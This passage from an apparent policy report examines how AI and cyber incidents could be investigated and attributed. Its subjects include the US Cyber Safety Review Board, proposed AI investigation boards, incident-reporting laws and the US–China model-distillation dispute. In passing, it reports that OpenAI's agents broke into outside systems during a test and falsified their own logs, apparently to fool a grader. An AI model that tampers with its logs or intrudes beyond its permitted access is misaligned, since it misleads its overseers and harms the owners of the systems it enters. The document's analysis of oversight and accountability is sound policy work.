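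The jury figures don't apply to a body on which the accused has a seat, because courts remove jurors who have an interest in the outcome and defendants have no representative on the jury. The dissents in investment arbitration are a better guide. If those panels had needed unanimity, between one in seven and one in five cases might have ended without an award, or with one weakened to win the dissenter's vote. That is probably an underestimate, because a member with a veto can also demand changes in cases where an outvoted member would have signed without dissenting.

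The danger Feddersen and Pesendorfer describe, that members vote against their own private information, seems smaller for investigators than for jurors. Investigators have to publish reasons and they share most of their evidence, so they have less private information to vote against. Something similar could still happen under consensus. A diplomat who doubts a finding may see that all the engineers accept it, assume that they know better and not object. The engineers may in turn have deferred to whichever of them had worked with the model before. This would be less likely if each member wrote an opinion before the first discussion.

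Coughlan's point about mistrials has the opposite implication for investigations of AI incidents. Prosecutors can put a case to a second jury with much the same evidence, but by the time of a second investigation, the developer may have retired the model and deleted the logs. A failure to agree then ends the matter, and the accused party can carry on much as if it had been cleared.

A jury must decide a criminal charge as a whole or count by count, but investigators can divide their question much further and use a different voting rule for each part. A body might require unanimity to name the model that acted, since records can settle that and an engineer's dissent would be a real warning. It could decide by majority who authorised the act, because the accused party's nominee has the strongest motive to refuse that finding. The nominee could then no longer block the finding they were appointed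 to prevent. They could still block the finding about the model, but that is where the evidence is most likely to bring everyone to agree.

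## The Cyber Safety Review Board and the US bills for an AI investigation board

The US Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB), which worked from February 2022 to January 2025, included both government officials and company experts. It had no power to compel evidence, but it published a report severely criticizing Microsoft after hackers read the email of senior US officials. In 2026, after AI agents had broken into several companies' systems, members of Congress from both parties proposed successor boards that would also investigate AI.

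### Officials and company experts on one board

President Joe Biden ordered the board's creation in May 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set it up the following February with 15 members. The order reserved places for people from industry and for several departments and agencies, including the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA. Robert Silvers, a senior DHS official, chaired the board, and Heather Adkins, a security executive at Google, was his deputy. The industry members kept their jobs but did not represent their employers.

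Board members had to step aside from any case in which their employer or finances gave them a stake. The board worked by consensus, and none of its three reports contains a dissent. It could ask companies and agencies for documents and interviews, but they could refuse.

The board's main trigger was a "significant" cyber incident, which federal policy defines as one likely to cause demonstrable harm to interests such as national security, the economy or public safety, according to Federal News Network's *Establishing a cyber safety review board*. CISA scores incidents from 0 to 100 to help judge their severity. But the president or the DHS secretary could also convene the board at any time, so in practice the administration decided which cases the board took.

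### The stolen Microsoft key

In May and June 2023, hackers read the Microsoft Exchange Online email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The victims included the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The hackers took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. The department was able to spot the intrusion itself because it paid for a more expensive service with detailed logs, which many other customers lacked. It told Microsoft on 16 June.

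The hackers had a copy of a signing key. When someone logs in, Microsoft's systems issue a token that tells the mail server who the user is, and sign it with a secret key. Anyone with that key can forge tokens. The hackers' key dated from 2016 and was meant only for personal accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks let it also sign tokens for business and government accounts. Microsoft should have retired the key by 2021. But that year it stopped replacing such keys by hand, after a replacement caused a major outage, and it had not yet automated the process.

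The CSRB spent about seven months on the case and gathered information from 20 organisations and experts. Adkins stepped aside because Google sells a competing email service, and Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of CrowdStrike, took over as acting deputy chair. The board published its report on 2 April 2024. It concluded that the intrusion was preventable, blamed "a cascade" of avoidable errors by Microsoft, and called the company's security culture inadequate. It also found that other cloud companies had controls that Microsoft lacked.

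But the board could not establish how or when the hackers had obtained the key. In September 2023 Microsoft had published a theory that a system crashed in 2021 and saved a copy of its memory that included the key, and that the hackers later found this file through an engineer's compromised account. In November Microsoft told the board that it had not found any such file containing the key. It didn't correct its public account until 12 March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked whether it would. By then Microsoft had examined 46 hypotheses, including theft by an insider, and could not confirm any. Its logs from the relevant period no longer existed.

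Not knowing how the hackers got the key only slightly weakened the board's finding against Microsoft. The key would have been useless to them if Microsoft had retired it on time, and useless against government accounts if the checks had worked. Similarly, the Dogger Bank commissioners held the Russian admiral responsible without knowing what his lookouts had seen. But the board could say much less about how to prevent another theft without knowing how this one happened.

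The board accepted the assessment that the hackers belonged to Storm-0558, Microsoft's name for a group affiliated with China, and that their aim was espionage. It named no individual and published no evidence of an order from a Chinese official. China denied involvement. In the terms used here, this was a partial operational attribution, to a group with links to a state. R Street Institute's *The next step in federal cybersecurity* recounts a 2018 argument by Paul Rosenzweig, a former DHS official, that any computer safety board should accept from the start that attribution is difficult. The CSRB mostly avoided the difficulty by concentrating on what Microsoft could have done differently.

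The board's composition made that easier. Nobody on it had reason to defend China, and Microsoft had no seat. The US government, one of the victims, had chosen every member, so all of them were party-appointed by the definitions used here. That might have biased the board towards blaming Microsoft over its government customers. But Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a House committee in June 2024 that the company accepted responsibility for every issue the board had raised, so the criticism is hard to call unfair.

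Microsoft's cooperation is weaker evidence that a board does not need subpoenas, because the company sells a great deal of software to the government and had much to lose by refusing. The board also would not have learned that the crash theory had failed if Microsoft had not told it.

### What critics told the Senate

In January 2024, while the Microsoft review was still under way, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs held a hearing, *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), on whether to make the board permanent. DHS had already drafted legislation to do so, *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023), under which the secretary would have set up the board within the department in consultation with the attorney general.

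The Washington Times (2024) reported that DHS also wanted subpoena power for the members, some of whom worked full time for companies. This power would make conflicts of interest more serious, because a company could no longer refuse to show its records to a board that included a competitor's employee, as it could under a voluntary system.

The board used recusal to handle conflicts of interest in the Microsoft case, but the members who step aside may be the ones who know the subject best. Adkins, for example, had spent much of her career defending a cloud company against state hackers. DFRLab's *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), a brief from the Atlantic Council, a think tank, favoured a mix of full-time and part-time members and a public process for handling conflicts. Full-time members would have no employer to protect, and part-time members would keep the board in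 touch with current practice.

Supporters of subpoena power argued that companies would not otherwise tell the whole story. A report on adapting the aviation model to cybersecurity, quoted by OODA Loop, predicted that most reviews would be nearly impossible unless companies had to cooperate. Microsoft's cooperation with the board suggests that the prediction was too pessimistic for a prominent case. It may still be right for smaller companies with fewer government contracts, or for facts that a company knows but the board hasn't thought to ask about.

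Critics also questioned the choice of cases. Biden had ordered the board to begin with SolarWinds, a Russian espionage operation that had compromised several federal agencies. Instead the board reviewed a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of free software, and then a group of young hackers called Lapsus$. Wheeler (2024), a cybersecurity executive, accepted in testimony that a new board had good reasons to do simple investigations first and build trust. But the industry already largely knew the lesson of the Lapsus$ review, that weak or missing login checks let hackers in. The administration said the board skipped SolarWinds because others had already studied it closely. But the government had been both a victim of SolarWinds and responsible for some of the defences that failed, so its officials would have been judging their own government.

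Herr (2024), who worked on the Atlantic Council's cybersecurity programme, asked the senators for patience. The first American body to investigate civil air accidents dates from the 1920s, but the NTSB did not take its current form until the 1970s, after long arguments about its membership and independence. The comparison is fair, but the CSRB lasted less than three years and did not have the time to improve that the NTSB's predecessors had.

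### The dismissal

In January 2025 President Donald Trump's administration dismissed the board's members, as Barnabi reports in *Lawmakers urge DHS to reestablish Cyber Safety Review Board disbanded by Trump*. Within a day or so of the inauguration, the acting DHS secretary ended all current memberships of the department's advisory committees, citing misuse of resources. The order covered many bodies unrelated to cybersecurity. Nothing in it suggests that the findings on Microsoft were the reason, and Microsoft had in any case accepted them seven months earlier.

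At the time, the board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese espionage campaign against American telephone companies, and the inquiry ended without a report. Four Democratic senators later cited the campaign in asking DHS to bring the board back, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senators Call for Reestablishment of Cyber Attack Investigation Group*. The board does not appear to have resumed work by early December 2026.

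Russia needed its Security Council veto to end the panel on chemical attacks in Syria, whereas one memo ended the CSRB's work, because the board existed by executive order and its members had no fixed terms that bound the department.

### Senator Markey's board

On 24 September 2026, Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act. The president would nominate the board's five members and the Senate would confirm them for five-year terms, with no more than three from one party. According to Johnson (2026), *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*, the board could subpoena witnesses and would employ its own engineers, malware analysts and forensic experts.

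The seats would be divided by political party, and no lab or deployer could appoint a member. A former lab employee could still be nominated, and the Senate would decide how much that mattered. The president's party could hold three of the five seats, enough for a simple majority. The NTSB has the same limit of three, and its members signed the Tempe and Mountain View reports without dissent. But the parties disagree much more about AI regulation than about air and road safety.

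Fixed terms and Senate confirmation would make the members harder to dismiss than those of the CSRB, but might not fully protect them. In May 2025 Trump removed Alvin Brown, the NTSB's vice chairman, before his term ended. An administration can also leave seats empty. The US Chemical Safety Board is supposed to have five members but had only one for much of 2020 to 2022.

The bill covers hacking broadly but excludes most other harm from AI. According to ExecutiveGov, the board would investigate major incidents affecting federal civilian systems and other systems, especially those that support critical infrastructure. It would also examine near misses and failures of government oversight. The opening port case would qualify if the port were American. A strike like the one on Minab would not, even though software may have contributed to it.

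Under Markey's bill, the board would work "without assigning legal fault or liability", so it could not decide that a company had broken the law or owed its victims money. It could still identify the model that acted, the company that ran it and the decisions that let the incident happen, and it would have to publish its findings. The CSRB also had no authority to decide legal liability, but it called Microsoft's security culture inadequate.

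### The ROOT CAUSE Act

Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, introduced a second bill, the ROOT CAUSE Act, in the House on 18 November, with Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, as co-sponsor. It would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the board would establish the causes of major cyber incidents and recommend ways to prevent more, but it would have no power to regulate, and its reviews would not assign civil or criminal liability.

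The bill includes rules on membership, conflicts of interest and access to information, but the magazine doesn't describe them, so it is unclear whether company experts would sit on the board as they did on the CSRB. Published accounts don't mention a subpoena power. The accounts of the two bills also don't mention whether members could publish dissents. Dissents would matter on a board divided by party, because a majority finding alone would not show whether members had split along party lines.

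A majority of the board would have to vote to open a case. The bill also requires published criteria for choosing cases and regular oversight by Congress, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. The criteria answer the complaint that the CSRB took easy cases, because readers could compare the board's choices with them. But the majority vote could block an awkward inquiry before anyone has gathered evidence, leaving no report for a minority to dissent from.

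The bill's main weakness is that it puts the board inside CISA. CISA protects federal civilian networks and helps companies respond to attacks, so the board would sometimes have to examine CISA's own work. The NTSB had the same problem with the Department of Transportation before the 1970s, and Congress eventually separated them. However, a board in an existing agency could probably start sooner, with staff who already receive reports of intrusions.

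The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, which Senator Mark Warner of Virginia proposed in July, would instead create an AI Risk Board at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Federal agencies would choose its members, which would give the government every seat even though agencies themselves deploy AI.

Neither house appears to have voted on any of these bills by early December 2026. Any not enacted when the current Congress ends in early January will expire, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. The bills' prospects in the House may improve because Democrats take control of it in January. At a House Oversight Committee hearing on 2 December, Democrats promised investigations of AI companies and new rules (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*).

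### How a board would hear about an incident

A board can investigate only the incidents it knows about. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief published on 18 September 2026 by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, points out that existing reporting duties had not brought the year's incidents to light. The public learned of them from independent researchers, from disclosures by AI companies and victims, and from government evaluators.

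Since January 2026, a California law known as SB 53 has required developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to GovAI, California officials said that the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face did not meet the threshold.

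The law's definition of a critical safety incident suggests why. It includes a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, and unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) with the same result. It also includes harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and nobody has suggested losses on that scale.

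The fourth kind, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring outside a test designed to provoke this, is closer. OpenAI's agents had falsified parts of their own logs, and the test was designed to measure hacking, not deception. But the deception must also show a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the outside investigators thought the agents had mostly been trying to fool an automated grader. The officials' reading is therefore defensible, though a regulator who considered the log tampering more serious might have decided otherwise.

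New York's RAISE Act, which is due to take effect in January 2027, allows only 72 hours for a report. It builds on California's law, so its shorter deadline may not help with incidents that fall below the same kind of threshold.

The European Union's reporting duty is broader in one respect, because its definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report such incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident. But according to GovAI, EU rules do not require an independent outside investigation or require developers to share what they learn with the industry.

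Several federal bills would add a duty to report incidents, but at least one would not have covered the incident that prompted it. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It would give companies 15 days to report a covered incident to DHS, which could order them to shut a system down. But the bill covers only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and only systems that a company offers to others, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026). The attack began inside a test, and most of the agents ran on a model OpenAI had not released.

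Moran's separate AI Incident Reporting Act comes closer to covering such cases. Developers would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department about events such as a model's attempts to evade human oversight, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. The department would have 48 hours to notify congressional leaders of the most serious incidents.

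State duties could also disappear. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, another bipartisan House bill, would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in some areas, including incident reporting. Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, proposed in November to keep state laws that protect people more than the federal rules, but no revised text had appeared when Broadband Breakfast reported on it.

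GovAI recommends extending mandatory reports to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. Together, these changes would have covered the Hugging Face attack and the Claude incidents. It also wants developers to preserve specified data and make AI agents easier to trace, which would help with technical and operational attribution. Sufficiently serious cases would trigger a compulsory independent investigation, and developers would have to plan repairs and have them checked. To encourage early and candid reports, GovAI suggests trialling safe harbours, which protect a company from some penalties if it comes forward.

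Markey's bill relies on a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near misses. That may work for companies that want to warn others, as it has in aviation, but a lab with an embarrassing incident could stay silent, and the board's subpoenas would be of little use until somebody else noticed the incident.

A national reporting duty also leaves out foreign victims. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal used by Services Australia, the country's social services agency, and OpenAI learned of it in August. Johnson reports that Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, said the company had not told him until 10 September, when it sent its findings to a general government inbox. Neither American board would have a seat for Australia, and neither bill appears to let a foreign government request a case or comment on a draft, as Egypt could in an air crash investigation.

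### The case against a new board

Republicans and industry groups argued at the December hearing that the government already has the laws it needs. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, pointed to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and to laws on fraud and theft. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit, wanted agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission to do more. Chilson argued that people had designed the test environments, issued the credentials and supervised the runs, and that the law could hold them to a standard of reasonable care.

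Chilson's account of the incidents is largely right and matches what OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute admitted about their own tests. But existing laws are a poor substitute for an investigation. The CFAA requires intent to gain unauthorised access, as Johnson notes, and in many of these cases no human asked an agent to break in. A negligence lawsuit could assign responsibility, which neither proposed board could do, but it needs a victim willing to sue and may end in a confidential settlement, as Uber's case did after the Tempe crash. Courts also rarely tell other companies how to avoid the same accident.

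Duplication is a greater concern when several bodies want the same evidence. After one incident, a lab could face California's emergency services office, the EU's AI Office, the Federal Trade Commission and a new board, each with its own deadline and demand for logs. Congress could reduce the burden by letting one report satisfy several reporting duties. It could also leave small incidents to the companies, so that the board investigated only a few cases a year.

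Burlison also warned that a rule that takes two or three years to write may not fit the technology by the time it applies. This concern applies more to detailed technical rules than to a board, which would study incidents as they happened. It does suggest keeping the legal definitions broad. For example, the exclusion for structured testing in the AI Kill Switch Act was already out of date when its sponsors introduced the bill.

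Trade secrets are a harder problem. To find out why an agent misbehaved, investigators may need details of how a lab trains its models, and competitors and foreign intelligence services want those details too. Anthropic redacted METR's assessment of its AI research for this reason. A board with subpoena power would collect such material from every major lab in one place. The government might not keep it secure, since the CSRB's best-known case began with hackers reading officials' email.

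A board could limit the risk by examining the most sensitive records at the lab and keeping only its notes. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center accepts that investigators may have to restrict some reports, or sections of them, to classified channels. The NTSB already handles manufacturers' secrets, and the law limits what it may disclose. The main difference from METR's situation is that the board, rather than the company, would decide what to remove.

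A formal investigation could also delay public disclosure. Hugging Face published its timeline within two weeks of disclosing the attack, and METR's team published its findings about four weeks after that. The CSRB's report on Microsoft came out more than nine months after the State Department reported the intrusion. If a new board copied the NTSB rule under which Tesla lost its party status, a lab would also have an official reason to say nothing in the meantime.

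Neither bill, as reported, requires such a rule, and Congress could instead let companies publish early as long as they gave the board the same evidence. Lawyers may still advise companies to stay silent if victims could use the companies' statements or the board's report in court. The Belfer Center recommends separating fact-finding from fault-finding so that companies can share details without fear of penalties, but concedes that it will be difficult to do this while still letting courts and regulators punish poor security. Protecting only what companies tell the board, and leaving the underlying logs available to victims who sue, would limit accountability less than a general immunity would.

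## Proposals for an international attribution body

In September 2026 the US government accused six Chinese companies of copying American AI models on an industrial scale, and China rejected the accusation. The two countries have no neutral forum for the dispute, and the boards proposed in Congress would be American. Since 2014 researchers and companies have designed several international bodies to attribute cyber attacks between states that distrust each other, but nobody has built one.

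### The accusation

The alleged copying was by distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. Labs routinely distil their own large models to make cheaper ones, and the practice is not itself illegal. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors, and Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China.

On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and CISA published an advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They alleged that since at least late 2024 the companies had extracted billions of tokens of output from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies listed the models each company had supposedly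 copied, including 18 for Moonshot. MiniMax allegedly tried to convince Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that it was a MiniMax product. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the alleged disguises included fraudulent accounts and "transfer stations", a grey market of resellers that makes requests hard to trace.

Some of the most specific public evidence comes from an AI lab, Anthropic. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed each campaign with high confidence, using IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, corroboration from other companies. It traced metadata to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched metadata to the public profiles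 of senior staff at Moonshot. It also compared the timing of MiniMax's requests with that company's public product plans. Anthropic wrote that it was making the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome, but it published totals and descriptions rather than records that an outsider could check.

By Anthropic's figures, MiniMax accounted for about 13 million exchanges and DeepSeek for about 150,000, less than 1 per cent of the three companies' total. The government's advisory nevertheless covered DeepSeek most extensively. Both accounts may be right, since the advisory covered more labs and a longer period, but nobody outside can reconcile them.

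The dates also need explaining. SecureWorld reports that DeepSeek's alleged campaign contributed to the training of its R1 and V3 models and targeted Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4, among others. But DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later, before those three American models came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, but they also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it left out the cost of the copied data. That figure was for the original V3, which could have used outputs only from older American models, such as early versions of GPT-4. An independent investigator would have asked the agencies about this before publication.

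### How China and the companies answered

None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the accusations a deliberate attack on China's progress in AI. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called them unfounded, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. In July, China's commerce ministry had accused many American companies of distilling Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

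Chinese researchers have openly described distilling American models. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published in NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, includes a 2024 university paper whose researchers used about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to help train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. In 2025 Alibaba researchers described generating training material with GPT-4. These papers do not show that Alibaba ran the later and larger campaign alleged in the advisory, but they make a blanket denial hard to defend.

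The two governments discussed the issue in Chengdu in July. According to a US official, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and was open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. NDTV reports that Chinese developers have since asked their own regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection. So the parties disagree about the rule as well as the facts, and an investigating body could resolve only the factual dispute.

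### Who holds the proof

The American labs have the account records, which can show who sent the requests, at least when the customer did not use a reseller. The resellers know their customers but have little reason to testify about an illicit business. Anthropic described one network that managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Only the Chinese companies have the training data, which would show whether they used the outputs and how much. American intelligence agencies may have other evidence that they would not want to reveal.

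The labs' records support operational attribution to the company behind the accounts. They provide much less evidence of cause, meaning how far copying explains the progress of Chinese models. A US official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

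The agencies were most cautious about the Chinese state's role, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld found no direct evidence for this in the advisory. According to NDTV, Chinese policy documents encourage distillation in manufacturing but do not tell companies to distil American models. Awareness is also far short of the "effective control" that would make a private company's conduct attributable to a state.

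Still, the accusation could have consequences before anyone tests it. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has threatened to sanction companies whose distillation amounts to theft. The agencies also advised labs to secretly alter the answers they give suspected distillers. The Next Web points out that customers wrongly suspected would get worse answers without knowing it.

### Four designs for cyber attacks

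Proposals for bodies to attribute cyber attacks addressed similar disputes, in which one government blamed another's hackers and kept most of its evidence secret. *Confidence-Building Measures in Cyberspace*, a 2014 Atlantic Council report by Healey, Mallery and colleagues, recommended ways for private organisations to build trust without extensive legal or political action by states. It also proposed a multilateral council to attribute major attacks and adjudicate the resulting disputes. Of the report's proposals, the council depended most on governments, because it could not adjudicate between states that had not accepted its authority. The report only outlined the council, so the founding states would have had to agree on the voting rule, the standard of proof and the treatment of secret evidence.

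A 2016 Microsoft paper on norms for state conduct in cyberspace proposed an international forum in which government and company experts would examine serious attacks together. Brad Smith, the company's president, returned to the idea in February 2017, calling for technical experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society to investigate attacks and publish the evidence when it pointed to a state. His model was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. The body's findings would depend more on technical evidence and review by other experts than on a vote, and it would leave any punishment to governments.

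The comparison with the IAEA makes the proposed body look stronger than it would have been. The IAEA's inspectors enter nuclear sites under agreements that the states concerned have signed, and a board of governments decides what to do about their reports. The experts on Microsoft's proposed body would have had no comparable right to enter a military hacking unit. Publishing the evidence would also have been difficult, because government members could not have released classified material. Their colleagues would have had to leave it out or endorse something they had not seen.

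A 2017 RAND Corporation study, funded by Microsoft, proposed a Global Cyber Attribution Consortium of experts from universities, research organisations and security companies, with no formal representation for any state. RAND had reviewed recent cases and found that investigators used no standard method and no common measure of confidence, so the public often had good reason to doubt their conclusions. The consortium would take a case when the victim asked for help and cooperated. It would publish its findings for others to examine, use a shared confidence scale and have no role in enforcement. Secret intelligence might still guide its members' investigations, but they could hardly base a published finding on it.

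Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology's Internet Governance Project, including Milton Mueller and Brenden Kuerbis, argued for a model even closer to academic science, a transnational network of independent experts based mainly in universities. One team would publish its data and methods, and others would try to reproduce the result or show where it went wrong, so the network would not need to vote on a verdict. A finding would stand if it survived this review, which is slower and less definite than a ruling. The process could not use classified evidence because nobody else could test it.

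### Why the designers disagreed about states

The disagreement over including governments is about whether credibility or access matters more. Governments have the best intelligence on other governments and can act on a finding, so a body that excludes them may know less and achieve less. But in these disputes they are also the suspects, the victims or the victims' allies, and RAND concluded that even the appearance of state influence would damage a finding's credibility. The Syrian case supports part of this argument, but it also shows that states can end a panel they don't sit on.

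An attribution body that excludes governments can still have conflicts of interest. Security companies sell protection against the hackers they name, and large technology companies are often victims of attacks or partly to blame for them. Microsoft was both in 2023, when hackers used a stolen signing key to read its customers' email. A university network avoids most of these conflicts, but it depends on governments and companies for its data, and they can stop supplying it.

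Governments did little to support any of the four. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed that states should substantiate accusations of wrongful acts in cyberspace. In 2018 Britain's attorney general said that no law obliged a state to disclose the evidence behind an attribution. A state that believes this gains little from an outside body that might contradict it, and the accused states had even less reason to want one. Perkovich et al., writing for a joint project of American and Chinese think tanks, list cybersecurity accountability and dispute settlement among the subjects on which the two countries disagree about public attribution.

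Neither the council proposed by the Atlantic Council nor the consortium proposed by RAND was ever set up. The CyberPeace Institute, which Microsoft helped found in Geneva in 2019, helps victims and documents the harm that attacks do, but it is not the tribunal of experts that Smith had described. The Georgia Tech group formed a network of researchers to work on the idea, but the network does not appear to have become a regular source of public attributions. Governments have mostly issued joint statements with their allies instead. When Britain and the United States blamed Russia for NotPetya in February 2018, several other governments supported them within days. Such support gives an accusation more political weight, but the supporters may all be relying on the same intelligence.

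### International plans for AI incidents

The most prominent new mechanism is a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents between the United States and China. The White House announced it after a summit in Washington on 25 September 2026, along with a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The two leaders also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports. Bessent later described the AI channel as a direct way for each side to alert the other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

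Such a channel could matter a great deal in the first hours. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked how either government would convince the other that no attack was under way if AI agents entered sensitive infrastructure. OpenAI took four days after Hugging Face disclosed an attack to trace it to its own agents. If Washington had called during those four days, it could have said only that nobody yet knew whose agents they were.

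The channel does not include an inquiry, and neither labs nor deployers have a published role in it. An investor quoted in the same article asked who would sit at each end and whether the text defined an incident, which might be a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash. At their next summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, the leaders promised more cooperation on AI but made no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The distillation dispute would probably not qualify as an incident, since no AI system malfunctioned and the harm was commercial.

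Nayak and colleagues have drafted treaty language for cyber weapons that choose their own targets. A state that authorised such a weapon would be responsible for the harm it did within the limits of its authorisation, even if no human had approved the particular target. To avoid responsibility, the state would have to prove both that it had kept a high degree of human control over the weapon and that the harm came from an action outside its programmed limits. The draft leaves a gap for cases like the port, because a state could argue that an agent that had left its list of permitted networks was no longer acting within its authorisation. Nayak and colleagues also leave attribution unresolved, so some other body would have to establish whose weapon it was before the treaty could apply.

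None of these plans gives seats to labs, states and deployers together. Under the American bills, a government chooses the members, and in the US-China channel, governments are the only participants. METR's investigations come closest to involving the labs as partners, but they depend on a contract with the lab under investigation.

### Could the UN's scientific panel investigate?

The UN already has a standing body of AI experts, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly created it by consensus in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 from a list drawn up by the secretary-general. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries had applied. According to the UN's *FAQ*, members serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality. The members elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino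 journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs.

The panel's membership would suit an international inquiry better than any American board's, but its mandate would not suit one. The panel assesses existing research and reports to governments each year. It can also write briefs on subjects it considers important, as it did after the Hugging Face attack, but it can't order anyone to provide logs or testimony. It covers only non-military matters, which would exclude the Minab strike and any dispute over military hacking. It does not regulate or enforce rules, but a body can find facts without those powers.

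The panel could still review evidence that the parties had already published or chose to hand over. It can set up working groups and consult outside experts, and its findings do not need UN approval. In the distillation dispute, it could ask both governments the same questions and publish the ones each refused to answer. SAGO took a similar approach to the origin of COVID-19, with fewer members and no better access.

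It is less clear how the panel would deal with a serious disagreement. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, object that the panel presented a smooth consensus and noted only that "no member endorses every point". They want it to publish competing views, explain how it reaches conclusions and define what counts as consensus. Such a general caveat may be enough in a survey of research, where readers can look up the studies. It would be useless in an attribution, because readers would need to know whether the doubters disputed the evidence against a company or a phrase about future risks. SAGO's reports were more informative because their footnotes named members who objected to pursuing the laboratory hypothesis.

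The same critics question the panel's independence from governments and industry. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund support it, but the preliminary report gave no amounts or conditions and did not publish members' individual interests. The UN says members must disclose conflicts of interest, but the public cannot judge conflicts that are disclosed only inside an organisation. Tucker and colleagues call for a standing committee on such conflicts and rules on when members must step aside. They say they have found no evidence of capture. One of them, Virginia Dignum, sat on the advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

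In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. These ties do not show that any finding was wrong. But the two companies are the alleged victims in the distillation dispute, so China could cite the ties to dismiss an adverse finding, much as Russia dismissed the MH17 investigators.

Tucker and colleagues note that the panel warned about developers assessing their own systems, yet relied heavily on developers' evidence for its claims about what AI can do. An inquiry into distillation would have the same problem, since most of the records it could hope to see would come from the accusers.

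### Where each design would stall on the copying dispute

A council like the one proposed in 2014 would stall before it opened a case, because the United States and China would both have to accept its authority and agree on what law it should apply. Breaking a company's terms of use is a matter between the company and its customer, and no treaty clearly prohibits distilling a foreign model. Even if both governments agreed to a hearing, the council could find that thousands of accounts belonged to MiniMax and still be unable to say which rule, if any, China had broken.

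Microsoft's forum would have trouble finding suitable experts. The engineers who best understand requests to Claude or GPT work for Anthropic and OpenAI, and those who understand the training of Kimi or Qwen work for Moonshot and Alibaba. Excluding them all would leave experts who had to ask the parties how everything worked, but including them would give accusers and accused access to each other's trade secrets. The labs would also worry about revealing how they detect distillation, because a company that knew the signs could avoid producing them.

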